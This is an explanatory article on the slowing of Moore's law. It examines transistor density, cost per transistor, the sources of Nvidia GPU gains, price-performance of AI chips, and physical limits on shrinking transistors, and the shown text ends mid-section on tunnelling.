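# The end of Moore's law: expert forecasts, rising research effort and the future growth of AI compute

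## What Moore's law says and what its end could mean

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an engineer who described the trend in 1965 and co-founded the chipmaker Intel three years later. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch whose on and off states can represent one and zero, and a modern chip connects billions of them to calculate and store data. For half a century, the doubling made computers faster and cheaper at a pace few other technologies have matched.

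Many engineers now expect the doubling to slow or stop, and some think it already has. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "Moore's law" means, because people use the term for several quantities that once rose together but can now grow at different rates.

### Moore's two forecasts

Factories make chips by a process similar to printing. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes it in *The End of Moore's Law*, patterned light falls on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and sets off chemical reactions that deposit material in some places and etch it away in others. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Printing a circuit with fifty components takes no more labour than printing one with ten, so adding components makes each of them cheaper. But a single flaw can ruin a whole circuit, and a bigger circuit is more likely to contain one. Past some size,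 the factory throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again.

That trade-off is the basis of the original forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. (He counted resistors and capacitors as well as transistors.) The number was about 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975, which amounts to doubling every year for ten years. He had little evidence for this, as Brooks counts only four real data points on his graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. Moore called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, but saw no reason for it to change much within a decade.

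Moore's prediction had held up well enough by 1975 that he examined where the growth had come from. Under annual doubling, the number of components on the most complex chips should have grown about 65,000-fold since the first flat transistor of 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split that growth into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers pack about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning better circuit and device designs that wasted less of the surface.

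The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so Moore thought that cleverness, meaning better packing, could give at most another factor of four. This was an early case of a one-off gain, an improvement that engineers can make only once. He saw no such limit near for larger chips or finer lines. Those two sources alone had produced 640-fold growth in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the overall pace might settle near a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

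The two-year figure became the standard one. The lithography specialist Chris Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that Intel soon abandoned the type of memory chip behind Moore's argument because it made too many errors, yet microprocessors kept to roughly a two-year doubling. The popular "18 months" comes from Moore's colleague David House, who gave it as the doubling time for computer speed, which rose faster than the component count. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The cost condition keeps some of the economics of 1965 in the definition, though much everyday usage leaves it out.

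The two-year doubling continued because companies kept paying for the work it took, not because a law of physics required it. Mack calls the pace a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Brooks gives an example. When memory chips held 16,000 bits, every manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect 64,000, and so knew when it needed to have samples ready. Computer makers planned their products around the same schedule.

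### From doubling times to yearly growth

Some sources give the pace of Moore's law as a doubling time and others as a percentage per year. If something doubles every T years, its yearly growth is 2^(1/T) − 1. Doubling every two years is therefore growth of √2 − 1, or about 41% a year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore's 1965 rate) | 100% | 1,024-fold |
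| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |
| 2 years (Moore's 1975 rate) | 41% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| 4 years | 19% | 6-fold |

If the doubling time for transistor counts slips from two years to three, chips after a decade will have less than a third of the transistors they would otherwise have had. But a slowdown is far from a stop, since a technology that improves by 19% a year is still improving quickly by the standards of most industries.

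### Why smaller used to mean better in every way

To double the number of transistors in a given area, engineers have to shrink each one to about 70% of its former length and width, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about half. For decades this also roughly halved the cost of each transistor because, as Mack explains, manufacturers held the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant. They did this by using larger wafers, discarding fewer chips and buying printing machines that cost 100 times as much as those of 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast.

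Smaller transistors also switched faster without overheating the chip. This was possible because of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, now called Dennard scaling. If engineers reduce a transistor's voltage in step with its dimensions, the power used per unit of area stays the same. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. When dimensions and voltage shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, capacitance does too, so the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34 of what it was. The same area now holds 2.04 times as many transistors, and each can switch 1.43 times as often. The chip therefore does nearly three times as much switching for the same heat, since 0.34 × 2.04 × 1.43 is about 1.

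Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

The industry followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and other engineers at Stanford, Intel and IBM, shows that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and only then began to lower it with each generation. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold over the period studied, largely because designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved.

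Then the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and if engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold or accept slower switching. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold drops. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by only about 0.16 volts increases leakage a hundredfold. This relationship depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltages had barely fallen since the 130-nanometre generation. TechInsights' *Pat Gelsinger Takes us on a Trip Down Memory Lane* places the end of voltage scaling one generation later, at 90 nanometres, when an insulating layer inside the transistor had become so thin, at about one nanometre, that current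 leaked through it as well. Most accounts date the change to around 2005.

Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors and used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only with work that a program can split into parallel parts. So Dennard scaling ended around 2005, while transistor counts kept climbing in line with Moore's law. People who remember computers becoming dramatically faster every couple of years sometimes mistakenly date the end of Moore's law to that point, because shrinking transistors no longer brought automatic gains in speed.

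### What a "3-nanometre" chip is

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. According to the journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number used to match two dimensions that were about equal: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation cut both by about 30%, which doubled the density of transistors.

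In the mid-1990s, gate length and half the wire spacing diverged because manufacturers shrank gates faster than wires to gain speed. Chips from the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Later, the node number became smaller than both dimensions. When Intel introduced its 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long and half the wire spacing was 40 nanometres. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who has led the industry's forecasting of future nodes, told the journalist that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

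The nanometre figures in the names of new chip technologies, or nodes, are still shrinking. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports on the plans of imec, a Belgian chip research centre. Five silicon atoms side by side span about one nanometre, so a 0.3-nanometre feature would be about one and a half atoms wide, and nobody proposes to build one that small. Node names show the order in which technologies arrive, while the number of transistors per square millimetre shows how much denser each one is.

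### Four different endings

"Moore's law is over" can mean at least four things.

1. Features stop shrinking. Engineers can no longer make the parts of a transistor, or the gaps between them, any smaller.
2. Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, still rises but takes longer than two years to double.
3. The cost per transistor stops falling.
4. Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, stops improving.

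Any one of these could happen without the others. For example, density could keep rising after features stop shrinking, because manufacturers can stack transistors in layers. Samuel Moore estimates that a second layer might nearly double density, and imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* presents stacking as one of the main ways forward.

Whether Moore's law still holds can depend on whether it is defined by density or by cost. Suppose a chip measures 100 square millimetres, holds 10 billion transistors and costs $100 to make. Two years later the factory fits 20 billion transistors into the same area, but the more difficult process has raised the cost to $200. Density has doubled on schedule, but a billion transistors still cost $10, so the law holds only if it is defined by density. Now suppose the designers have also rearranged the new chip to suit one kind of arithmetic, and it runs four times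 as many operations per second as the old one. If prices follow manufacturing costs, the buyer gets twice as much computing per dollar, even though the cost per transistor has not fallen.

Mack's figures from 2015 show how the third ending could arrive while density was still growing. Over the previous decade, the cost of each unit of silicon area had risen about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25% a year. The cost per transistor had therefore fallen by 17 or 18% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the shrinkage had slowed to 9% a year with costs rising as before, the cost per transistor would have stopped falling, even though density would still have doubled about every seven years. Mack thought 2015 might turn out to be the turning point.

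Another measure is the number of transistors on a chip, which is density multiplied by the chip's area and can grow simply because chips get bigger. The usual definition of Moore's law uses this number. The energy and computing researcher Jonathan Koomey (2026) plots it for central processors from 1975 to 2025 in *What's next for computing?* and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Transistor counts are good evidence about the law as most people state it, but weaker evidence about density or cost.

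Because Moore's law has so many meanings, industry insiders can flatly contradict one another about it. A sponsored post from about the end of 2022 by SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip business, gives three examples. Philip Wong, of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, denied that the law was even slowing. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, predicted that his company would match or beat it for the next decade. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said it was no longer possible. Commercial interest probably explains some of the disagreement, since TSMC and Intel sell manufacturing, while Nvidia designs chips and pays others to make them. But all three could have been honest if Wong and Gelsinger were judging by transistor density and Huang by cost.

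### Counting the computing behind AI

AI researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, often written FLOPS and easily confused with FLOP, measures how fast a machine works. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, reached a peak of 1.9 billion FLOP per second, according to SemiAnalysis.

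Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train one AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the running time. For example, ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken the Cray-2 more than 500 million years.

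AI forecasters follow chip progress because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and the compute a developer can afford depends on its budget and on hardware price-performance. If price-performance stopped improving, training compute could grow only as fast as developers increased the money and time they spent on training.

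## What the record of chips shows

### Transistor counts and density

Over the full record, transistor counts fit the two-year doubling very closely. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* uses microprocessor figures that the computational scientist Karl Rupp collected. The average chip had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, or one doubling every 2.03 years.

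But a fifty-year average can hide a slowdown in the last ten. Forty years of doubling every 1.9 years, followed by ten years of doubling every 2.8, would also average 2.03. Newer data clearly points to a slowdown. Koomey based his conclusion about central processors on a database that his firm and colleagues at MIT had spent about two years building. He fitted a trend line to the transistor counts but gave no doubling time for it, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. He planned to release the full database in November 2026.

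Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Tirumala and Wong (2024) presented Nvidia's Blackwell design at the Hot Chips conference and listed the transistor count and silicon area of four generations of the company's GPUs. Dividing the transistor count by the area gives the density.

| GPU design | TSMC node | Transistors | Silicon area | Transistors per mm² |
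|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | 12 nm | 21 billion | 815 mm² | 26 million |
| Ampere (2020) | 7 nm | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 million |
| Hopper (2022) | 4N, a refined 5 nm | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |
| Blackwell (2024) | 4NP, a refined 4N | 208 billion | about 1,600 mm² | 130 million |

In the seven years from Nvidia's Volta to its Blackwell, the number of transistors per chip grew tenfold, or doubled every 2.1 years, which is very close to Moore's law. Transistor density grew only fivefold, doubling every three years, and its growth was slowing. Density rose 2.5-fold in the three years from Volta to Ampere, then took another four years to double. The transistor count kept pace with Moore's law because Blackwell consists of two full-sized pieces of silicon joined together.

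The table slightly understates TSMC's progress, since Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same node. Their successor, Rubin, moves to 3 nm and has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If those pieces are about as large as Blackwell's, the density is around 210 million transistors per square millimetre, and the doubling time since Ampere is about 3.6 years.

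Growth in the maximum density of logic circuits, the transistors that calculate rather than store data, has slowed by a similar amount. TSMC's 7 nm node of 2018 fitted about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre of these circuits, and its 2 nm node, which entered volume production in late 2025, fits an estimated 313 million, a doubling about every four years. Intel went from about 101 million at its 10 nm node in 2019 to an estimated 238 million at its 18A node in 2025, a doubling in nearly five years. Real chips are less dense because they also need memory, wiring and connections to the outside.

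Individual features have shrunk even less than these densities suggest. On 18A, neighbouring gates are about 50 nanometres apart, as they were on Intel 4 in 2023, and the finest wires are if anything slightly further apart. Intel gained density partly by moving the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without making anything smaller.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

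Processors keep the data they use most often in memory on the same chip. This memory, called SRAM (static random-access memory), usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Reading from it is much quicker than fetching data from a separate memory chip, so designers give it a large share of the chip's area.

SRAM cells stayed the same size, about 0.021 square micrometres, from TSMC's 5 nm node to the mainstream version of its next generation, 3 nm. For the generation after that, both TSMC and Intel report an SRAM density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre, a gain of just under 20%.

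This holds back the density of the whole chip. According to scaling estimates in *Defying Moore*, a study of chip economics in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, a circuit at 3 nm needs 64% of the area it needed at 5 nm. If half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM, and only the logic shrinks, the new chip takes up 82% of the old area (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5), so density rises by 22% instead of 57%. The densest 3 nm chips have about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than the densest chips before them, which falls between those two figures.

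### Did the cost per transistor stop falling at 28 nm?

The cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year when each node doubled density, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of MonolithIC 3D, argued in *28 nm* (2014) that this decline was over. He named the 28 nm node, which reached volume production around 2011, as the last one of Moore's law, and wrote that engineers could keep making transistors smaller but not cheaper.

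Much of the evidence for this comes from one consultancy, International Business Strategies. Or-Bach, in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, cites its table of the cost per logic gate (a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation), which rises with every generation after 28 nm. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, uses the same firm's figures to argue that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and had climbed back by the 3 nm node to a level last seen around 2005. Because they share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer of chips, is a more independent source. Or-Bach reports that in a course at a 2023 engineering conference, Shah showed transistor cost as having "stalled at 28 nm" and stayed flat since, which is a milder finding than the rise in the consultancy's figures.

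*Defying Moore* has figures that conflict with both versions. They are relative to the 12 nm node:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost of a transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On these estimates, the cost per transistor fell by 38% between 12 nm and 7 nm, by another 16% at 5 nm and by only 4% at 3 nm. Nvidia's chips offer a rough check. From Volta to Hopper, transistor density rose 3.8-fold, while the wafer price for the corresponding nodes rose 2.1-fold. The silicon cost of each transistor fell by about 45%, close to the 48% in the table. This calculation uses the same wafer prices as the table and leaves out design costs and chips lost to defects. These omitted costs would have to add about 80% to the cost of each newer transistor to cancel the saving.

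Part of the disagreement probably comes from the two sides considering different chips. Or-Bach was writing about most applications, and many chips contain a lot of memory and other circuits that shrink badly, or sell in numbers too small to repay an expensive design. A large GPU full of repeated logic is close to the best case for shrinking. Or-Bach's company also develops stacked chips, an alternative to shrinking, so he had a commercial reason to make the claim, though that does not make it wrong.

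The two sides disagree much less about the newest nodes. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the technology analysis firm Creative Strategies, describes the cost per transistor as nearly flat for years up to TSMC's 3 nm generation and now rising at 2 nm and its successor, A16. Mack's figures from 2015 showed that slower density growth alone can cause such a rise. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Moore's Law broken?* considers a density gain of 7% over two years, which would not offset general inflation of 4% a year, let alone the cost of extra manufacturing steps.

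The cost per transistor of large logic chips probably kept falling after 28 nm, but more slowly. The figures in *Defying Moore* imply a fall of about 11% a year between TSMC's 12 nm node of 2017 and its 3 nm node of 2023. The decline had almost stopped by 2023, and it may since have reversed.

### One GPU generation taken apart

AI chips have improved much faster than either density or cost. Nvidia gives the top speed of a Blackwell GPU as 10 petaFLOPS (10^16 operations per second) on four-bit numbers. It rates the later Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaFLOPS, 7.5 times the speed of the H100, the main Hopper product, so the H100 must reach 2 petaFLOPS. The H100 reaches that speed on eight-bit numbers because it cannot calculate in four bits.

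Blackwell's fivefold gain over the H100 breaks down as follows.

| Source of the gain | H100 | Blackwell | Gain | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 98 million per mm² | 130 million per mm² | 1.3× | Yes, but more slowly than in the past |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.0× | Yes, but they pay for the silicon each time |
| Number format | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2.0× | Barely, since few bits are left |
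| Matrix units, clock speed and the rest | | | 0.96× | Partly |
| Peak speed | 2 petaFLOPS | 10 petaFLOPS | 5× | |

The 0.96 is what remains after dividing the total by the other three factors. Only the 1.3 is Moore's law in the sense of transistor density.

The area doubled because of packaging, the technology for mounting and connecting finished pieces of silicon, called dies. A lithography machine can print only a little over 800 square millimetres in one exposure, and Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia builds its GPUs up to that limit. Blackwell exceeds it by joining two dies with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for them to work as one GPU. Engineers could join four or eight dies. But twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make, so adding dies makes a chip faster without lowering the cost of each operation.

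Shorter numbers do lower that cost. A circuit that multiplies four-bit numbers is much smaller than one for eight-bit numbers, so more of them fit into the same area. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, which makes calculations less precise. Nvidia has developed a four-bit format that it says often stays within about 1% of the accuracy of eight bits. Developers whose models need the longer format get only a 2.5-fold gain from Blackwell. There isn't much room to shorten numbers further, because three halvings took the industry from 32 bits to four and two more would leave a single bit.

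Matrix units are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which is most of the work in AI. They explain almost none of the difference between the two chips because both have them. The later Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster in the same format, probably because more of the chip is devoted to four-bit arithmetic.

Peak speed also leaves out memory, which sits on separate chips next to the GPU and often limits how fast a model runs. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, and 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second for the B200, the standard Blackwell product. A task that spends its time waiting for data would run 2.4 times as fast on the newer chip, not five times. Shorter numbers help here too, since Nvidia's four-bit format takes up about 1.8 times less memory than eight-bit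 numbers, which would raise the gain to about 4.3 times.

### Gains that engineers can make only once

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has done a similar breakdown over a longer period. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compared the K20X of 2012 with Blackwell and found that the speed of one GPU at running AI models had grown about 5,000-fold in twelve years. The factors were:

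- about 32 from shorter number formats,
- 12.5 from complex instructions, which include the matrix units,
- 3 from manufacturing, as Nvidia moved from 28 nm to 4 nm,
- 2 from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero,
- 2 from the larger silicon area.

These factors multiply to 4,800. A year earlier, Dally had split a 1,000-fold gain up to Hopper in the same way and credited manufacturing with only a factor of 2.5 (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia blog).

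Smaller transistors still mattered. Transistor density alone rose fivefold between Volta and Blackwell, more than the threefold gain that Dally attributes to manufacturing over a longer period. He cannot be counting all the extra transistors as a manufacturing gain. Many of them must have gone into the matrix units and other circuits that he lists separately, which designers could not have added without the space that smaller transistors freed.

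The gain from complex instructions shows most clearly why some improvements can't continue. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's example. A simple multiply-and-add then uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. One matrix instruction does up to 160 picojoules of useful arithmetic for the same preparation, and Dally puts the overhead at 16% of the useful work. The energy per unit of useful work has therefore dropped from 21 to 1.16, an 18-fold saving. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only another 14%.

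Sparsity is less dependable. It doubles the chip's speed only if developers have set enough of a model's numbers to zero in a pattern that the hardware supports. Nvidia's headline speeds often include this doubling, so Dally's figure for Blackwell is 20 petaFLOPS rather than 10.

Dally expects these methods to give roughly another tenfold gain, from better sparsity, number formats and data movement together. Rubin is some evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reports that it reaches 35 petaFLOPS for training in the same four-bit format as Blackwell. That is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed with only 1.6 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of 2.2 has to come from higher clock speeds, more electrical power or a larger share of the chip doing four-bit arithmetic. There was clearly still some room for improvement in 2024, although the last of these gains ends once the whole chip does four-bit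 arithmetic.

### What a smaller node is worth to AI software

*Defying Moore* asks how much faster AI would run if a company moved an existing design to a smaller node and changed nothing else. The answer depends on what the software is waiting for. Some operations are limited by arithmetic, some by the supply of data from memory and some by delays that neither would fix. If r is the share of running time in each group and s is the speed-up that the new node gives it, the overall gain is

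1 / (r_memory/s_memory + r_arithmetic/s_arithmetic + r_delay/s_delay).

In the study's model of a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the chip and each switches about 2.2 times as quickly. Memory is on separate chips and does not speed up. The study attributes 64% of a language model's running time to arithmetic, 26% to memory and 10% to delays. If the delays shrink 2.6-fold, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6), or about 2.9, whereas three generations of doubling would suggest a factor of eight. The speedup from 7 nm to 3 nm is only 1.45.

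The formula did reasonably well when the researchers tested it on two real GPUs. For the language model BERT, it predicted that Ampere would be 2.3 times as fast as Volta, and they measured 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8 when they measured 1.2. Both predictions were too high, so 2.9 looks more like an upper limit than an average.

In practice, companies improve memory too. Nvidia more than doubled memory speed between the H100 and Blackwell, and Rubin's 22 terabytes per second is nearly triple Blackwell's. So the result means that a smaller node brings much less when designers fail to improve everything around it, not that new AI chips improve by only 45% over several years. The researchers also designed a specialised AI chip for the old 12 nm node, and in their simulations it could outperform Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, which use 7 nm and 5 nm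 technology.

### What a dollar buys

The speed of individual AI chips, measured in a fixed 16-bit format, has grown by 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Newer chips also cost more, so the important figure for buyers is price-performance.

The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This measure of price-performance grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's law.

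Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. This removes most of the gain from shorter formats, so developers who can use four-bit numbers have done better than 49%. On this adjusted measure, Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's data shows that the GB200, a Blackwell product, has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, which implies that it costs about 1.4 times as much. Nvidia was selling twice the silicon for 40% more money. It could do that because manufacturing makes up only part of the price and Nvidia's margin is high.

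The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, offered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay. If Nvidia's margins fell, price-performance could rise quickly for a while without technical progress, but that too would be a one-off gain.

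The record covers only three years, and the trend rests largely on a single change of generation. Price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over sales. The result also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives the trend more support. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra product, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, making it 37 times as cost-effective. That is again 49% a year over nine years, although it includes a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units, which the P100 lacked.

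By this measure, Moore's law has not ended for AI hardware, even though transistor density now takes three to five years to double and the cost per transistor has nearly stopped falling.

### Room at the top

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that improvements in software, algorithms and hardware design could replace some of the performance gains lost as transistors stop shrinking. They call these three areas the "Top" of computing, and semiconductor physics and manufacturing the "Bottom".

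While chips improved automatically, programmers had little reason to write efficient code. They often solved a new problem by adapting a program written for a harder one. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary of the paper, gives an example. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as a program written for the purpose, a stack of twenty is about a hundred times slower.

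The paper's main demonstration multiplies two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Schardl (2023), one of the co-authors, uses the same example in an MIT course, with these running times:

| Version of the program | Running time | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python, a language that is easy to write but slow | 21,042 seconds | 1 |
| C, a language closer to the hardware | 1,156 seconds | 18 |
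| Loops reordered | 178 seconds | 118 |
| Compiler's optimisations switched on | 55 seconds | 385 |
| Work split across all the processor's cores | 3.0 seconds | 6,921 |
| Problem divided into smaller blocks | 1.3 seconds | 16,197 |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 seconds | 53,292 |

All versions do the same calculation. Reordering the loops helps because the program then reads numbers in the order they are stored in memory, and smaller blocks let it reuse data already on the chip. The paper's own measurements, as recorded in Mytton's *Paper notes*, differ somewhat, with a 47-fold gain from switching to C and a 62,806-fold gain overall.

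A gain of more than 50,000 times equals almost sixteen doublings, or over thirty years of Moore's law. But it can't be repeated, because by Schardl's figures the final program already runs at about 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so perfect code would be only 2.4 times faster. Few programs start out as inefficient as the first version did. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* acknowledges in its abstract that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will suffer from diminishing returns. Koomey repeated the basic argument in 2026 and added that capturing the gains would take changes in organisations and business models as well as in technology.

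AI developers have less to gain from this sort of tuning than most programmers do, because they and Nvidia have already spent years optimising matrix multiplication. Better algorithms are more promising. *The Price of Progress* (2025), co-written by Neil Thompson, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen five- to tenfold a year for leading AI models. Hardware improving by 49% a year accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7 comes from better algorithms and economic forces such as competition between sellers. Of these two, only better algorithms reduce the amount of computing a task needs.

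## Why engineers expect shrinking to stop

Several separate problems make each generation of transistors harder to shrink than the last. A few cannot be overcome, at least with the kind of transistor chipmakers use today. Most are rising costs, which companies can keep paying as long as buyers think the chips are worth the price.

### Current that leaks over and through the barrier

Current in a transistor flows from a source to a drain through a strip of silicon called the channel. A gate beside the channel raises or lowers an energy barrier between the source and drain. When the transistor is off, the barrier is meant to hold electrons back, but some get over or through it.

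Electrons get over because heat gives them a spread of energies, and the share with enough energy to clear the barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises. To cut the current tenfold, the gate voltage has to change by at least

S = (kT/q) × ln 10,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature in kelvin and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature (300 K), kT/q is 25.9 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.30, so S is about 60 millivolts. This is the best case, in which the whole change in gate voltage reaches the channel. The leakage example from Horowitz and colleagues, a hundredfold for 0.16 volts, works out at 80 millivolts per tenfold change.

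The limit keeps the supply voltage high, because the same voltage has to turn the transistor firmly off and drive a strong current when it is on. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, which has been hard to lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would only halve it, whereas the earlier fall from 5 to 0.7 volts cut it about 50-fold.

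In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts. But at that voltage the on and off currents differ only about fourfold, and Ho and colleagues expect that the error correction needed in complex circuits would cancel the energy savings. Studies of small circuits such as multipliers put the most efficient voltage at around 0.2 volts. Below that, a circuit runs so slowly that the extra leakage during each calculation outweighs the energy saved on switching.

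Transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier cannot go below 60 millivolts at room temperature, but other devices can. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (Castelano, Lipan and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments that reached 2.3 millivolts by letting fast electrons knock others loose, and less than 30 millivolts in vertical nanowires. *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor* (2026) simulates a device that reaches 15 millivolts with the help of a gate layer that amplifies the voltage. None of these has replaced the ordinary transistor in mass-produced processors. Cooling an ordinary transistor also lowers the limit, which is proportional to temperature and falls to about 15 millivolts in liquid nitrogen, but refrigeration itself takes energy.

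Electrons get through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, in which an electron has a small chance of appearing on the far side even though it lacks the energy to get over. That chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Tunnelling first became a serious problem in the insulating layer between the gate and the channel. Chipmakers got around it from 2007 by switching to hafnium-based insulators, which give the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker layer.

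They can't do the same for the channel, because its length is what they want to shrink. For a simple rectangular barrier of length L, the chance of tunnelling is roughly e^(−2κL), where κ depends on the barrier's height and the electron's effective mass. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and a typical effective mass for silicon, 2κ is about 2.4 per nanometre, so each nanometre removed raises tunnelling about elevenfold. At ten nanometres, tunnelling is negligible compared with the current that flows over the barrier, but at just under five nanometres the two are about equal. Electrons tunnel through real barriers more easily than this, because the drain voltage thins them. For that reason, *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) argues that an older estimate of 1.2 nanometres for the shortest possible silicon channel is much too low.

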